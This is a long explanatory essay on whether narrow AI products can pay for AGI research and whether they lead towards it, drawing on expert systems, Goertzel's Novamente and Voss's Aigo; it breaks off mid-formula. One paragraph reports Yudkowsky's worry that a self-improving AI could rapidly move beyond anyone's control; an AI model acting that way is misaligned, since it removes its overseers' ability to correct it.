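# Can narrow AI products pay for artificial general intelligence, and do they lead to it?

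## Two questions: paying for AGI and getting closer to it

Artificial general intelligence (AGI) is an AI system that can learn and do the range of mental tasks a person can. Narrow AI is a system for one task or a few related tasks, such as playing chess or diagnosing blood infections. Computer scientists have wanted to build AGI since the 1950s, but nearly all the AI that companies sold before the 2020s was narrow.

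Research towards AGI takes years, and somebody has to pay for the researchers and computers. Since the late 1990s, people trying to build AGI have argued over whether to sell narrower products along the way. Their argument involves two questions that are easily confused. The funding question is whether selling AI products can pay for AGI research, either through revenue or by attracting investors. The path question is whether the technical work behind a product also helps to build AGI. The two can have different answers. For example, a company could fund AGI research with the profits from a chess program without reusing any of the program's code.

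### The term and the people who took it up

The founders of AI wanted to build thinking machines and did not need a separate term for general intelligence. *Artificial General Intelligence* (Wang, 2007), an online introduction to the field, says that many AGI researchers regard AGI as the original AI, with the "G" added to distinguish it from the problem-specific work that "AI" had come to mean.

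Mark Gubrud of the University of Maryland used the phrase "artificial general intelligence" in 1997, in *Nanotechnology and International Security*, a paper about future arms races. He meant systems, conscious or not, that "rival or surpass the human brain in complexity and speed", reason with general knowledge, and could replace a person in essentially any industrial or military operation.

The people who made the term common came up with it separately. Around 2002 Ben Goertzel, a mathematician who ran AI software companies, was editing a book on ambitious approaches to AI with his colleague Cassio Pennachin. Their working title was "Real AI", which Goertzel knew would annoy people, since narrow AI is real too. He emailed friends to ask for a better one. Goertzel writes in *Who coined the term “AGI”?* that Shane Legg, a former employee of his who later co-founded DeepMind, suggested the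 title they chose. But Peter Voss, who had started a company to develop AGI, told Camille Morhardt in an interview for Intel that he, Goertzel and Legg tried various ideas and settled on the title together. They rejected "strong AI", which the futurist Ray Kurzweil was using, partly because philosophers had already given it another meaning and partly because its opposite, "weak AI", seemed insulting to people who had built a chess computer that could beat anyone. The book was published as *Artificial General Intelligence* at the end of 2006.

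Its opening chapter, Pennachin and Goertzel's *Contemporary Approaches to Artificial General Intelligence*, defines AGI more demandingly than Gubrud had. It describes a program that solves a variety of complex problems in a variety of domains and controls itself, with its own thoughts, worries and feelings. The program must also learn from its surroundings and its teachers, and get better at new types of problem as it meets more of them.

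### Why they had little money

Goertzel says openly that a main reason he built a community around AGI was to attract money and volunteers to his own projects more easily. In Muehlhauser (2013), *Ben Goertzel on AGI as a Field*, he recalls asking Bruce Klein, a futurist whose chief interest was human immortality, to help find investors. Klein had no success for a while and concluded that they first had to make the subject respectable. They held a workshop in Bethesda, Maryland, in 2006, which drew about 40 researchers. Admission was free, so the organisers paid for the workshop out of their own limited savings, mostly Klein's. Goertzel discovered there how many AI researchers had AGI ambitions, or even projects, that they kept quiet about for fear of harming their reputations. A full conference followed in 2008.

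That fear arose after early general-purpose programs had disappointed. The General Problem Solver broke a goal into smaller subgoals until simple rules of thumb could deal with each one. It could solve the Towers of Hanoi puzzle, but it learned nothing from doing so. Programs that searched through every possible sequence of actions ran out of time and memory in any realistic setting, so researchers turned to smaller, simpler ones. Terry Winograd's SHRDLU, finished in 1971, conversed in English about toy blocks on a simulated table, but hopes of extending its methods to ordinary language failed.

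In Britain, a critical report by James Lighthill in 1973 led the Science Research Council to cut its AI funding. *If It Works, It's Not AI* (Phillips, 1999) says that the US military research agency DARPA moved during the 1970s from funding institutions and individuals to funding specific projects, which made things harder for AI laboratories. How bad the decade was is disputed, and *How the AI Boom Went Bust*, a historical column in Communications of the ACM, argues that AI research grew steadily through the 1970s and that the supposed "first AI winter" never happened. There is less dispute that by the 1980s most of the field had changed direction and worked on separate sub-problems with special-purpose solutions.

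Many researchers assumed that these solutions would add up to general intelligence. Pennachin and Goertzel thought this was only partly true. They argued that the best way to build one ability on its own is often very different from the best way to build it inside a complete mind. This is the technical version of the path question, which companies had already tested on a large scale in the 1980s.

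### The expert-system boom and its collapse

An expert system stores a specialist's knowledge as if-then rules, and a separate program, the inference engine, chains the rules together to reach a conclusion. "Knowledge engineers" interviewed the specialist, wrote the rules, tested them and went back to the specialist whenever an answer was wrong. The best-known example was XCON, which the computer maker Digital Equipment Corporation (DEC) used to turn customers' orders into working configurations of its VAX machines. XCON's first release had 480 rules, and DEC estimated that XCON and a related system saved it more than $40 million a year. Almost every textbook and magazine article on expert systems repeated the story. Investors put money into the field, and so did governments, which were alarmed by a Japanese programme to build a new generation of intelligent computers. *Implications for AI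 Research* (Senator, 2026) gives about $1 billion as the usual estimate of investment in 1985 alone.

An expert system became unreliable at the edge of what its rules covered, had no common sense and could not learn, so people had to update its knowledge by hand. By 1989 DEC had 59 technical staff maintaining its expert systems, and few other companies could afford anything similar. Several start-ups sold "shells", inference engines for which customers wrote their own rules. Shells were the most general product the industry made, but customers wanted systems that already contained the knowledge of their own trade, because gathering that knowledge was the main expense. By the end of the decade the boom was over, and research funders favoured particular applications, such as image understanding, over general approaches to AI. Drew McDermott, a Yale professor, had warned in 1984 of the danger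 that start-ups would fail, money for anything connected with AI would disappear, and everybody would hurriedly rename their projects.

### Four combinations

XCON saved DEC a great deal of money but did not lead to more general AI. Adding rules about computer cabinets only made the program better at handling computer cabinets. Other cases had different results. Each of the two questions can be answered yes or no, so there are four possible combinations.

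| | The work leads towards AGI | The work does not lead towards AGI |
|---|---|---|
| **Products make or save money** | Chatbots built on language models, from 2022 (the path is in dispute) | Expert systems such as XCON, 1980s |
| **Products make little or no money** | Neural-network research, early 1980s (if language models are on the path) | Japan's Fifth Generation project, from 1981 |

Language models are neural networks trained to predict text, and products that run on them now earn tens of billions of dollars a year. But the main AI textbooks of the late 1970s and 1980s dealt only with symbols and rules, and Elaine Rich's 1983 textbook dismissed learning in random networks in two sentences. An investor applying a commercial test that year would have stayed away from neural networks. Researchers kept working on them under other labels, such as machine learning and pattern recognition,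 until the approach took over the field in the 2010s.

Japan's Fifth Generation project brought together government, universities and companies to make AI a reality by 1992. It produced neither general intelligence nor the commercial dominance that Americans had feared. Pennachin and Goertzel blame its pure engineering approach, which lacked an underlying theory of mind. They add that AI researchers wrongly concluded from it that trying to build a whole mind was inherently a mistake. If they are right, the project's failure also made later AGI work harder to fund.

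The table simplifies the history. Both entries in its left-hand column depend on the judgement that language models lie on the way to AGI, and anyone who rejects that judgement has to move both to the right. The XCON entry is also more relevant to whether narrow AI leads to AGI than to whether it can pay for it. DEC was a computer manufacturer with orders to fill, so its savings show that narrow AI can be worth money, but not whether a company that wanted AGI would manage to spend such money on it. XCON did help fund AI indirectly, since its fame helped draw investors to other AI companies, but most of that money went into more expert systems.

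Doug Lenat began Cyc in the 1980s, with money from an industrial consortium, to write down everyday common sense in formal logic. He hoped the program would eventually know enough to teach itself the rest by reading, and he estimated that the groundwork would take roughly 2,000 person-years. A private company took over the project in 1994 and still licenses it to customers. Pennachin and Goertzel judged that Cyc had drifted from its original aim and become a useful database with a specialised reasoning engine.

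### What "dead end" can mean

Critics of selling narrow AI on the way to AGI often call it a dead end, meaning that a product's techniques, staff or revenue cannot carry over to the next step. The term covers at least three different problems, and the AI companies of the 1980s had all of them.

Some techniques fail as steps towards AGI but are useful elsewhere. Hand-written rules were a dead end for anyone who wanted a machine that learns, but they worked well for other purposes. Senator notes that rule processing became a feature of databases from Oracle and other companies. He uses "dead-end" to describe stand-alone AI systems, which had to give way to ordinary business software with some AI inside.

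A company can also be unable to change direction, even if its engineers know which direction is right. Phillips describes expert-system firms that had "handcuffed" themselves to Lisp, the favourite programming language of university AI laboratories. Lisp suited quick experiments, but corporate computer departments hardly used it and Lisp programmers were scarce and expensive, so customers put very few of the systems into service. The firms that later struggled to live on corporate customers alone were those with the best university connections, which had won large early government contracts. Investors also pressed for a product, because one more copy of a program costs almost nothing to make, but customers needed months of consulting before the software was useful. Neuron Data, which had started out in standard programming languages, fared better than firms that switched late. Its choice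 of language gave it more flexibility as a business but did not make rule-based software more general.

The market can also disappear. Symbolics and Lisp Machines Inc. built expensive computers designed to run Lisp. General-purpose workstations from Sun and Apollo, which had far more customers, overtook these machines at much lower prices. DARPA, whose spending had made up a large part of the AI market, cut that spending in the late 1980s. We can learn little about a technology from a loss like that. At the end of 1987 DARPA also gave up its flagship attempt at a self-driving land vehicle, yet work it had paid for at Carnegie Mellon University became an important foundation for later self-driving research.

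An argument about dead ends can go wrong if it switches between these meanings. For example, good management might have helped a firm avoid the Lisp problem, but it would not have turned 480 configuration rules into a system that learns.

### Whose AGI?

Whether a product is a step toward AGI also depends on the definition of AGI, which is disputed. OpenAI, the maker of ChatGPT, defines it by the ability to outperform humans "at most economically valuable work". Gubrud's 1997 definition was similarly practical, referring to mines, factories and battle plans. Under such definitions, the two questions are nearly the same, because each new type of job that customers will pay a machine to do is progress toward AGI, however the machine works. Pennachin and Goertzel's definition depends a good deal on how the machine works. XCON did valuable work but barely counts as progress by that standard,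 because its knowledge grew only when DEC's staff wrote more rules.

Blili-Hamelin, Graziul and colleagues (2025), in *Stop treating 'AGI' as the north-star goal of AI research*, object to the economic definition because it reduces scientific and social questions to a financial measure. They also warn that the shared term creates an "illusion of consensus" among people with different goals. They propose dropping AGI as the field's guiding aim, which seems more than the problem requires. For judging a product, it would be enough to say each time which definition of AGI is meant.

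Wang's survey shows that AGI projects have different aims. Some try to copy the structure of the brain, others human behaviour, others the ability to solve practical problems, and others some general principle of rationality. He argues that the best route to one of these aims is usually a poor route to the rest. Wang traces much of the current disagreement over language models to one reading of "general", under which an AGI can solve every problem humans can. That reading makes language models look like the right route. It also helps explain why some prominent computer scientists say AGI already exists, as Scientific American's *In the Race to Artificial General Intelligence, Where's the Finish Line?* reports. Wang regards all such announcements as personal opinions.

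Legg now describes AGI on a scale. In The Decoder's *Deepmind co-founder Shane Legg sees 50 percent chance of "minimal AGI" by 2028*, "minimal AGI" is an artificial agent that can handle the mental tasks most people typically perform, and "full AGI" covers everything human minds have managed, including new scientific theories and symphonies. He expects three to six years between the two. Whether a narrow product leads to AGI can therefore depend on which level is meant, because its underlying technique might be enough to reach minimal AGI but not full AGI.

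## The argument that the early stages of an AGI cannot be sold

A company could be right that AGI is achievable and still have nothing to sell for most of the time it takes to build. Goertzel expected his own system to begin at the level of an infant and learn its way up, and nobody hires an infant. The argument has four steps:

1. General intelligence has to grow through developmental stages, as a child's does.
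2. At each early stage, the system is worse at any paid task than a program built for that task.
3. Part of a mind does not give a proportional part of its abilities.
4. So there is little to sell until the work is nearly done, and the research needs patient money, which is funding from donors, investors or a parent company that does not require early revenue.

No author seems to have defended all four steps. Goertzel supplied most of the first and third. Eliezer Yudkowsky, a researcher at the non-profit Singularity Institute for Artificial Intelligence, argued for versions of the second and fourth on mailing lists in the early 2000s. Goertzel spent years trying to sell products based on his unfinished system, so he cannot have thought the conclusion was strictly true.

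### Raising an AGI from infancy

The first premise draws on the Swiss psychologist Jean Piaget, who divided childhood into four qualitatively different stages. Adams, Arel and colleagues (2012) summarise them in *Mapping the Landscape of Human-Level Artificial General Intelligence*. In the sensorimotor stage, up to about age two, infants learn to grasp, crawl and search for hidden objects. In the preoperational stage, up to about six, children acquire language and mental images but cannot yet coordinate them logically. In the concrete operational stage, they learn to reason about categories and numbers. In the formal operational stage, adolescents become able to reason about hypothetical events.

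Goertzel and his colleague Stephan Vladimir Bugaj adapted this scheme for Novamente, the AGI system that Goertzel's company of the same name was developing. Their four stages were infantile, concrete, formal and reflexive. They defined each stage partly by what the system could do and partly by how it chose which of many possible inferences to make next. The reflexive stage goes beyond Piaget. In a talk, Goertzel (2007) described it as full self-understanding, and said an AI could eventually go further and completely modify its own mind. Novamente was still at the infantile stage, and he thought it important to "ascend that ladder methodically", making sure the system had mastered each stage before it moved on. He estimated that a working artificial infant was about a year away with a bit more funding.

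By 2010 he was aiming for a "toddler" with a body in a virtual world or a robot. It should be able to respond sensibly to the instruction "Build me something surprising out of blocks", which requires language, some physical skill and an idea of what other people expect. Researchers would then teach the toddler, study it and build on it, perhaps by joining it to narrow programs with superhuman skills.

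The Kurzweil Library's *Essentials of general intelligence*, an essay by Voss, gives one reason an AGI would need a childhood. In Voss's view, the mark of general intelligence is the ability to acquire knowledge and skills and apply them appropriately, not a large stock of them. A newly built learner would therefore be ignorant for the same reason a newborn is.

This supports only a weak form of the first premise, that an AGI starts out knowing little. The argument also depends on the order in which the system learns. In Piaget's sequence, the abilities that employers pay for, such as fluent language and abstract reasoning, come late. A machine that could write a decent business letter before it could find a hidden toy could be sold almost from the start.

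Adams and his eleven co-authors, including Goertzel, considered whether AGI research should follow the order of human development. They had met at a workshop in Tennessee in 2009 to draw up a roadmap. They took one of its axes from Piaget's stages and the other from Lev Vygotsky, a psychologist who emphasised what children learn from other people and their culture. But they decided that the roadmap should not prescribe an order. Researchers in developmental robotics and deep learning usually wanted to start with perception and movement, while those who favoured logic preferred to start with language and inference. Adams and his co-authors also noted that some psychologists see childhood development as mostly gradual, without distinct stages. Short-term memory, for example, improves steadily through early childhood.

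Language models have since shown that an AI can learn many skills that customers will pay for without learning in the order that children do. They learned mainly from text and could write essays and computer code without first learning to crawl or stack blocks. Someone who doubts that language models are on the way to AGI can still argue that a real AGI would have to develop as a child does, but that is now a claim about one type of design and needs its own evidence.

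### What could an AI company sell in six months?

In January 2002, members of the Extropians mailing list, a forum for futurists, discussed how an AI start-up could survive. A participant writing as Reason pointed out that venture capitalists would want revenue within six months, and asked what an AI company could sell by then. Yudkowsky (2002), in *Re: rambling question on AI*, answered that the company could produce "a toy program that is totally off the development path to general AI".

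He expected the first crude general intelligence to be a system whose modules communicated with each other while the whole did nothing interesting. Anyone who wanted a product before that point would have to build something less than a general intelligence. That would require different work, done in different ways and only partly useful later, and he feared getting bogged down in it.

Reason (2002), in *RE: rambling question on AI*, was not convinced that the early stages of an AGI cannot be sold. Reason argued that five developers with four months and a quarter of a million dollars could produce software that retailed for half a million. The first version was usually a compromise, and the full vision took several more years. Reason asked why AI should be any different. An AI company could also license a single useful component, hire out its staff as consultants or publish a book. Reason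 thought a sideline was not all that destructive if it kept the company in business.

The two were partly answering different questions. A book about AI might pay some salaries, which bears on funding, but Yudkowsky was worried about whether the work would lead to AGI. His objection was also narrower than his first reply suggested. The next day Yudkowsky (2002) wrote that he did not mind selling intermediate steps as long as they were true spin-offs of the core project. He objected to simplified projects that a company took on in place of the real one because an investor wanted something quickly. On that view, an early stage might well have commercial uses, but nobody could promise them by a particular date.

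In *Re: rambling question on AI*, Anders Sandberg (2002), who was working on neural networks in Stockholm, observed that every AI project needs test environments. Researchers could earn money from theirs by making them compatible with computer games. Game developers would save a lot if they had a general AI that did not need special tuning for each game, and players would give the system a large amount of experience to learn from.

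Entertainment seems like a good way to avoid the second premise, because the customer is not paying for competent work. Clumsiness that would make an accounting program useless can be charming in a puppy.

### Virtual pets

In the interview *Ben Goertzel* (Nason, 2007), Goertzel said that Novamente had paid its bills from 2001 to 2006 with software consulting, in fields ranging from bioinformatics to computational finance. Early in 2007 it decided to concentrate on characters for virtual worlds. He thought this fitted its AGI work better, and that a small software firm would make more money in one niche.

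That September, HowStuffWorks reports, Novamente and the Electric Sheep Company announced that they would bring AI to online worlds such as Second Life, where people meet and trade through animated characters. They would start with pets that became smarter as they interacted with their owners. According to Geoff Duncan of Digital Trends, the pets would find their own way around, make inferences, act in groups and learn from each other. The Escapist reported that talking parrots and babies might follow, and Goertzel expected a strong market for smart pets.

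The research plan also gave the owners a role as teachers. UgoTrade (2007), a blog about virtual worlds, reported Goertzel's view that anyone who released virtual pets or babies would also get a huge number of people to teach them. In his interview with Nason, he compared this to how Google had become more useful by using the links people put in their web pages. If the plan had worked, customers would have paid for the system's early development and done much of the teaching.

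Novamente had a demonstration by the following spring. According to the Kurzweil Library's *Virtual pets can learn just like babies* (2008), the company planned to release a pet to users of virtual worlds later that year. The pets did not solve Goertzel's funding problem. In 2010 he wrote that Novamente could pay for only a small amount of AGI work, through application projects, and that he still lacked the money to build the toddler.

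One small company's experience is weak evidence about entertainment in general, but the plan had a problem that a larger company would also have faced. An owner who mainly wants a charming pet may prefer one with good animation and a hundred scripted tricks to one that really learns but learns slowly. The second premise applies here too, since the young AGI is competing with a program built specifically to be charming. To win, it would need customers who valued the learning itself. Some AI researchers also doubted that virtual worlds were rich enough for a character to develop general intelligence in them.

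### Forty per cent of a brain

The third premise is the most technical. Goertzel described Novamente's three main algorithms to Nason. Probabilistic Logic Networks drew uncertain conclusions by combining logic with probability theory. MOSES evolved small computer programs to meet a specification. Economic attention allocation selected which knowledge and procedures the system should attend to at a given moment.

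Goertzel believed that each of these algorithms could in principle lead to a thinking machine by itself. In practice, each would run into a combinatorial explosion, in which the number of possibilities grows exponentially as problems become more complex. Suppose a reasoning program has ten inferences to choose from at every step. A ten-step argument can then take 10<sup>10</sup>, or ten billion, forms. If a second component rules out all but two of the options at each step, only 2<sup>10</sup>, or 1,024, are left. Without the second component, the program would be about ten million times slower on this problem, and the gap would widen with every further step.

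In Goertzel's design, the algorithms passed subproblems to each other so that each limited the others' combinatorial explosions. He calls this cognitive synergy. If he is right, a system with only two of its three main parts may do almost nothing recognisably intelligent. Yudkowsky similarly describes modules that communicate while the whole system does nothing interesting.

By 2010 Goertzel's teams had implemented perhaps 40% of his design, depending on the measure. He wrote that "40% of a brain doesn't yield 40% of the functionality of a whole brain", and that this was especially true of their 40% because they had chosen which parts to build largely to meet the needs of Novamente's paying projects.

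Many complicated machines are like this. Half an aeroplane, for example, cannot fly. But the premise concerns the abilities of the whole mind, and a company could try to sell the parts. Goertzel (2001) had proposed this after his earlier company, Webmind, failed. In *Cognitive Bioscience*, he asked members of another futurist mailing list, SL4, to invest in a firm that would sell software for analysing genes and proteins. He told them that his team's tools had already beaten the competition at sorting texts, retrieving information and predicting financial markets. The software would share its core algorithms with his AGI design, and the profits would pay for increasingly ambitious work on "real AI".

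This was a sales pitch, and its forecast of $20–80 million in revenue for 2003 is a reason to read the rest of it carefully. But the plan is consistent, because a component can be a good narrow tool even if it contributes little to general intelligence until the other components are there. So the fourth step follows from the third premise only if the parts also have little value separately.

### Why progress is hard to see

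Cognitive synergy makes it hard to judge an unfinished project. If general abilities appear only once most of the parts are working together, a project that is going well can look like a failing one for years.

The 2012 roadmap was partly an attempt to provide landmarks. Adams and colleagues described seven scenarios for testing an AGI. In one the system has to learn unfamiliar video games, in another it attends a virtual or robot preschool, and in a third a robot enters a stranger's house and makes coffee. They also listed 14 areas of human competence, including memory, planning and social interaction. If a system did well on tasks covering a quarter of the list, in several scenarios, they would consider that interesting progress. Half would be very substantial progress, and 90% would mean the system was almost an AGI.

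These percentages count abilities that a system has demonstrated, whereas Goertzel's 40% counted parts that programmers had built. If the third premise is correct, a project with 40% of its parts built could score close to zero on the roadmap and still be on course. The roadmap would then be least useful in the early years, when a funder most needs it. It states that there is no obvious way to derive a precise measure of progress from its scenarios. It also repeats a warning from the researchers John Laird and Robert Wray that a design that meets some of the requirements for general intelligence may not extend to the others.

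A good score could also mislead, because someone could write a separate narrow program for each task and add a switch to choose between them. One of the roadmap's sample tasks for a virtual preschool is a standard test of whether children understand false beliefs. Ben puts a ball in a red box while Sam watches, then moves it to a blue box after Sam leaves, and the system has to say where Sam thinks the ball is. Rensselaer Polytechnic Institute's *Bringing Second Life To Life* (2008) had already announced a Second Life character that researchers were engineering to reason about other people's beliefs. If engineers can build in a single childlike ability directly, a system that displays it may not have developed as a child does.

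### What partial generality is worth

The second premise compares a young AGI with the best program for each task, but many tasks have no program because nobody has found it worthwhile to write one. A job worth $5,000 a year, for example, would not justify a program that costs $100,000 to develop. A system that could learn such a job tolerably well might find a buyer, even if it did nothing brilliantly.

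Justin Corwin, who worked at Voss's company, made a similar point on SL4 in 2004. *Re: Conservative Estimation of the Economic Impact of Artificial Intelligence* (Yudkowsky, 2004) quotes his essay at length and replies to it. Corwin expected slow progress at first, with only limited spin-off products, but thought AI would later take over jobs that were too general or too expensive for ordinary programming but did not need a human being. This category would expand in both directions as AI became cheaper and more capable, and he thought this would be the best period for making money. Others have gone further and argued that even a machine with the mind of a chimpanzee would be profitable.

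Corwin described the market for language models fairly well. The models summarise documents, draft emails and write short programs, mostly for tasks that nobody would have commissioned special software to do. Goertzel does not regard them as young AGIs. In an interview with Koetsier in *AGI in 3 to 8 years*, he called them narrow systems that look very general to us. He guessed that transformers, the type of neural network behind them, might make up 20% of an AGI's architecture. In *OpenBGI is Building its Initial Network*, Goertzel similarly allows that they may be a key component but not the main one.

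If he is right, language models are weak evidence about whether anyone would buy an infant AGI. But they are a large problem for the last step of the argument, because their large revenues come from a component that he guesses is about a fifth of the complete design. That component may be extremely valuable even if it has less than a fifth of a mind's abilities.

### Patient money and the need for a Sputnik

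Yudkowsky thought investors' impatience was perhaps the main reason for his institute to be a non-profit. He considered AGI one of the most complicated things in the world, and did not believe anyone would build it if a venture capitalist with voting control could demand a simpler version in six months. Corwin, who worked at a company and hoped to attract investors, admitted that he did not know how to defend AI research to someone who mainly wanted money.

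In his reply to Corwin, Yudkowsky gave another reason to be pessimistic about profits. An AI that became good enough to improve its own design might improve very quickly, because each improvement would make the next one easier. It could then go from having little commercial value to being beyond anyone's control, without the "nice little decade when AI makes money" that Corwin's case required. He also feared that researchers who spent their time persuading investors would stop thinking about whether their AI was safe. Companies have now sold language models for several years while the models improved, so AI has had at least part of its profitable period, but this does not show that later progress will also be gradual.

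Goertzel also looked for patient funders. The Real AI Institute (2001), a non-profit he had set up, asked for $500,000 in donations to support two scientists and 12 engineers for a year. But his first inquiries suggested that investors in the gene-analysis company would be much easier to find than funders for pure research, so he put most of his effort into the company.

In 2010 he worked out what he would need to build the toddler reasonably fast:

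| Staff | People |
|---|---|
| AI developers | 10 |
| Programmers for the underlying software | 5 |
| Robotics team | 5 |
| Virtual-world team | 5 |
| Testing, administration, project management and documentation | 5 |
| Goertzel, Pennachin and a business manager | 3 |
| **Total** | **33** |

At about $130,000 per person, including overheads, this came to $4.3 million a year. Computers and an office raised the total to around $5 million a year, or $25 million over five years. He thought $10 million might be enough if most of the work took place outside the United States and relied less on American staff. The toddler could take three years to build, or seven or eight, but he was sure there would be dramatic progress within three to five.

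Goertzel had met a fair number of people who could afford this and would have paid if they had been confident of success, but he could not easily convince them. An AI expert at their local university would probably tell them that human-level AI was centuries away. He and his colleagues had written a 900-page book about the design, but no donor was likely to read it, and it offered only a careful qualitative argument that the system would work. He concluded that he needed an "AGI Sputnik", a demonstration that would make people take AGI seriously, as the Soviet satellite had done for space flight. But building one would probably require the money it was supposed to attract, which he called a "familiar, obvious chicken-and-egg problem".

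The third premise makes the problem hard to avoid. If abilities grew in proportion to the work done, a tenth of the budget would produce a tenth of a toddler's abilities, and funders could use that result to decide whether to continue. Under cognitive synergy, the same money might produce nothing worth showing, so funders would have to rely on the builder's own estimates.

Goertzel's estimates changed considerably. In early 2007 he estimated that the artificial infant would take seven to ten person-years of work, but the 2010 plan for a toddler came to about 165. At a conference covered by The New Atlantis (2009), he recalled saying in a 2006 talk that it would take ten years to reach a "positive Singularity", a beneficial takeoff driven by smarter-than-human minds, and said that seven were left. *‘Baby AGI’ could be a reality in early 2025* (BillK, 2024) relayed a news report that he now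 expected an early prototype the following year. The forecasts from the 2000s assumed funding or effort that mostly never came, so they do not show that his design was wrong. But a donor in 2010 could not have known whether the project would succeed with enough money.

In the meantime Goertzel expected enough money to employ a handful of people for two years. Graduate students at Xiamen University in China were using his software to control robots, and Novamente's customers paid for small improvements to it.

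## How customers pull a general system towards narrow work

Novamente's customers kept a few of Goertzel's programmers employed, but they also influenced what the programmers built, because a customer pays for a result and rarely minds whether the software learned to produce it or somebody typed in the answer. Peter Voss, who has alternated between building AGI and selling AI products since 2002, describes how this can turn a general system into a narrow one.

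### One rule at a time

Suppose a flower company wants software to answer its telephones by Mother's Day. The developers have a program that can learn new concepts, a little as a new employee would. A caller asks for the same roses as last year, but sent to her sister's new address. To learn to handle this request, the program would need some understanding of orders, relatives, dates and houses. Teaching it all that could take weeks, with no guarantee that it would work by the deadline. In an afternoon, a programmer could instead write a rule that looks up last year's order and asks for an address.

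So the programmer writes the rule. The calls go better, and the programmer writes another for the next awkward request. After a few hundred rules, the agent is good at selling flowers, but a hospital that wanted an agent to book appointments would need a few hundred more. Meanwhile, nobody has done much to improve the part that learns, so writing a rule looks even more attractive the next time.

In *Commercial AGI is a Catch 22?*, Voss told the business analyst Faggella that hard-coding human knowledge is "always quicker and cheaper" if you want good results. This need not be true in the long run. If writing a rule takes one day and teaching the system the underlying concept takes 30, teaching takes less time once it replaces more than 30 rules. But a customer with a deadline pays for only one of those rules, and the rest may be for customers the company does not have yet.

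Voss and Jovanović (2023), in *Why We Don't Have AGI Yet*, call this the "Narrow AI Trap". Engineers in the trap solve the problem themselves, although the aim was to build a system that could solve it. The paper distinguishes the intelligence inside a system, which lets it adapt and solve problems by itself, from the external intelligence of the people who program it. Voss's usual example is IBM's chess computer Deep Blue. He told Intel that it was a product of the ingenuity of IBM's engineers and could not even play checkers.

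Besides customers, Voss and his co-author, Mlađan Jovanović of Singidunum University in Belgrade, blame academics' need to publish, companies' need for impressive demonstrations, and benchmarks that reward small improvements on familiar tasks. They trace all of these to a human instinct to show as much progress as possible in the shortest time, so a laboratory that lives on donations could also end up doing narrow work. As a safeguard, they suggest asking whether a piece of work is an identified step in a detailed plan for AGI. The rule about last year's roses clearly is not. But a company with the wrong plan could pass this test for decades.

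Voss made a stronger claim to Faggella, that narrow applications are "preferable and more effective" until a system is close to human level. This makes sense, because a system near human level could read the flower company's staff manual and start work, so teaching it would cost less than writing rules. A system well below that level would lose the contract to a competitor with a thousand good rules.

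This was a reasonable description of the learning systems that a small company could build in the 2000s. But it looks wrong as a general law, because businesses began to use language models for customer service while Voss was arguing that such models were nowhere near AGI. Developers still do a lot of work for particular uses. *Real-World Gaps in AI Governance Research* (Strauss, Moure and colleagues, 2025) lists software that fetches relevant documents, filters that block unwanted answers, and tools that monitor quality. Most of this is outside the model, however, so one customer's requirements need not make the model less useful to everyone else.

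### Webmind and Novamente

Webmind, Goertzel's first company, had 45 people doing AGI research from 1998 to 2001, 12 more than he asked for in his 2010 budget. On his blog, Multiverse According to Ben, he later called the prototypes valuable, partly because they taught him what not to do. When the company failed, he kept the basic design, which he had been refining since about 1996, but lost the team. He does not blame customers for how the research turned out. Webmind is better evidence of a different danger, that even a large AGI team can be lost when the business employing it fails.

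Novamente's customer projects largely determined which 40% of Goertzel's design his programmers had built by 2010. The telephone agent's rule about roses replaces something the system could have learned, whereas Novamente's customers paid for components that Goertzel wanted anyway, but in the wrong order. The order matters a good deal if he was right that the components show general ability only when they work together, because the two that suit a customer in finance may gain little from being combined.

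Goertzel thought the slow pace had been good for the design itself, since he had no large team to manage and could spend years reconsidering it.

### Voss and the call centres

Voss took a software company from a garage to a stock-market listing before he began studying intelligence. His next company, Adaptive AI, took about five years to get established and then sold software that answered phone calls for businesses. He would explain that everybody hates reaching a computer when they call a company, and that they would hate it less with his product. He used the proceeds to fund a separate research company, AGI Innovations.

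Voss's later company, Aigo, moved towards narrow work even though he knew the risk. Around 2019 the team had an AGI prototype that performed well in demonstrations. Voss recalls in *The Secret is Out* that the company soon turned to call centres and, "with eyes wide open", added many hand-written rules about language, logic and business to make the product reliable quickly.

Aigo's software succeeded commercially. One of its big customers was the group that owns 1-800-Flowers, and Voss told Intel that the software saved the group from needing thousands of call-centre operators. It kept a separate memory of each shopper, so someone who had bought chocolates for a niece's birthday might get a suggestion the following year. Voss puts total revenue from the commercial versions at more than $100 million.

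*Concepts is All You Need* (Voss and Jovanović, 2023) shows the technical drawbacks of years of commercial use of the engine. Early prototypes had vision, hearing and touch in a simulated environment. The commercial versions concentrated on speech and text, and by 2023 the main system no longer supported the other senses. Its rules and hard-coded functions had also become an obstacle, and Voss and Jovanović wanted to rebuild them as concepts that the system could learn and revise for itself.

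But hundreds of rules had evidently not destroyed the product's general ability to learn. In August 2023 Voss and Jovanović gave Aigo 419 simple statements, some of which corrected earlier ones, then asked it 737 questions. They might tell it that Tina wanted a dog and a cat, and later that she wanted only a cat. Aigo answered 89% of the questions correctly, against 35% for Anthropic's Claude 2 and less than 1% for OpenAI's GPT-4, which could not hold enough text in memory to do the test. Those two models are long out of date, and the test suited a system designed to absorb new facts. Voss and Jovanović themselves say that outsiders should ideally design such tests.

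In late 2024 Voss returned to working only on AGI. His team took the latest commercial engine, removed the hand-written rules and specialised code, and restored vision. About half of the 12 staff now write lessons and tests for the system, which they teach roughly as one would teach a child. About a year into this work, Voss reported, without giving test scores, that the system had reached the language and reasoning of a three- or four-year-old with less than ten person-years of effort. He said the team was working towards the level of a five-year-old.

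Voss says that about 50 more people could finish the job in 18 to 24 months, and he is looking for a strategic partner. FUTO's *Beyond LLMs* (2026), a February announcement of a talk by Voss, described the engine as still on its way to human level. His timetable deserves some caution, because when he ran Adaptive AI he mentioned 18 months and three years as possible waits for a near-human system with market uses. This time he does not plan to bring in commercial partners until the system can learn almost entirely by itself, which at least fits his view that customers are a distraction until then.

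### Do companies study fewer topics?

Goertzel and Voss are describing their own small companies, and a founder who is behind schedule on AGI has an obvious reason to blame customers. If customers pull AI work in general towards narrow problems, larger companies' publications might also show signs of it.

Klinger, Mateos-Garcia and Statholoupoulos (2020), in *A narrowing of AI research?*, looked for such signs. They collected 1.84 million preprints posted up to August 2020 and picked out those about AI. A topic model, which groups words that tend to occur together, sorted these papers into 750 topics, and they discarded 193 of the topics as too generic or too hard to interpret. They then measured the diversity of the research in three ways. Balance is how evenly the papers are spread over the topics. The Weitzman measure is how different the topics are from each other, however many papers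 each one has. The Rao-Stirling measure combines the two:

*D* = Σ *p<sub>i</sub>* *p<sub>j</sub>* *d<sub>ij</sub>*

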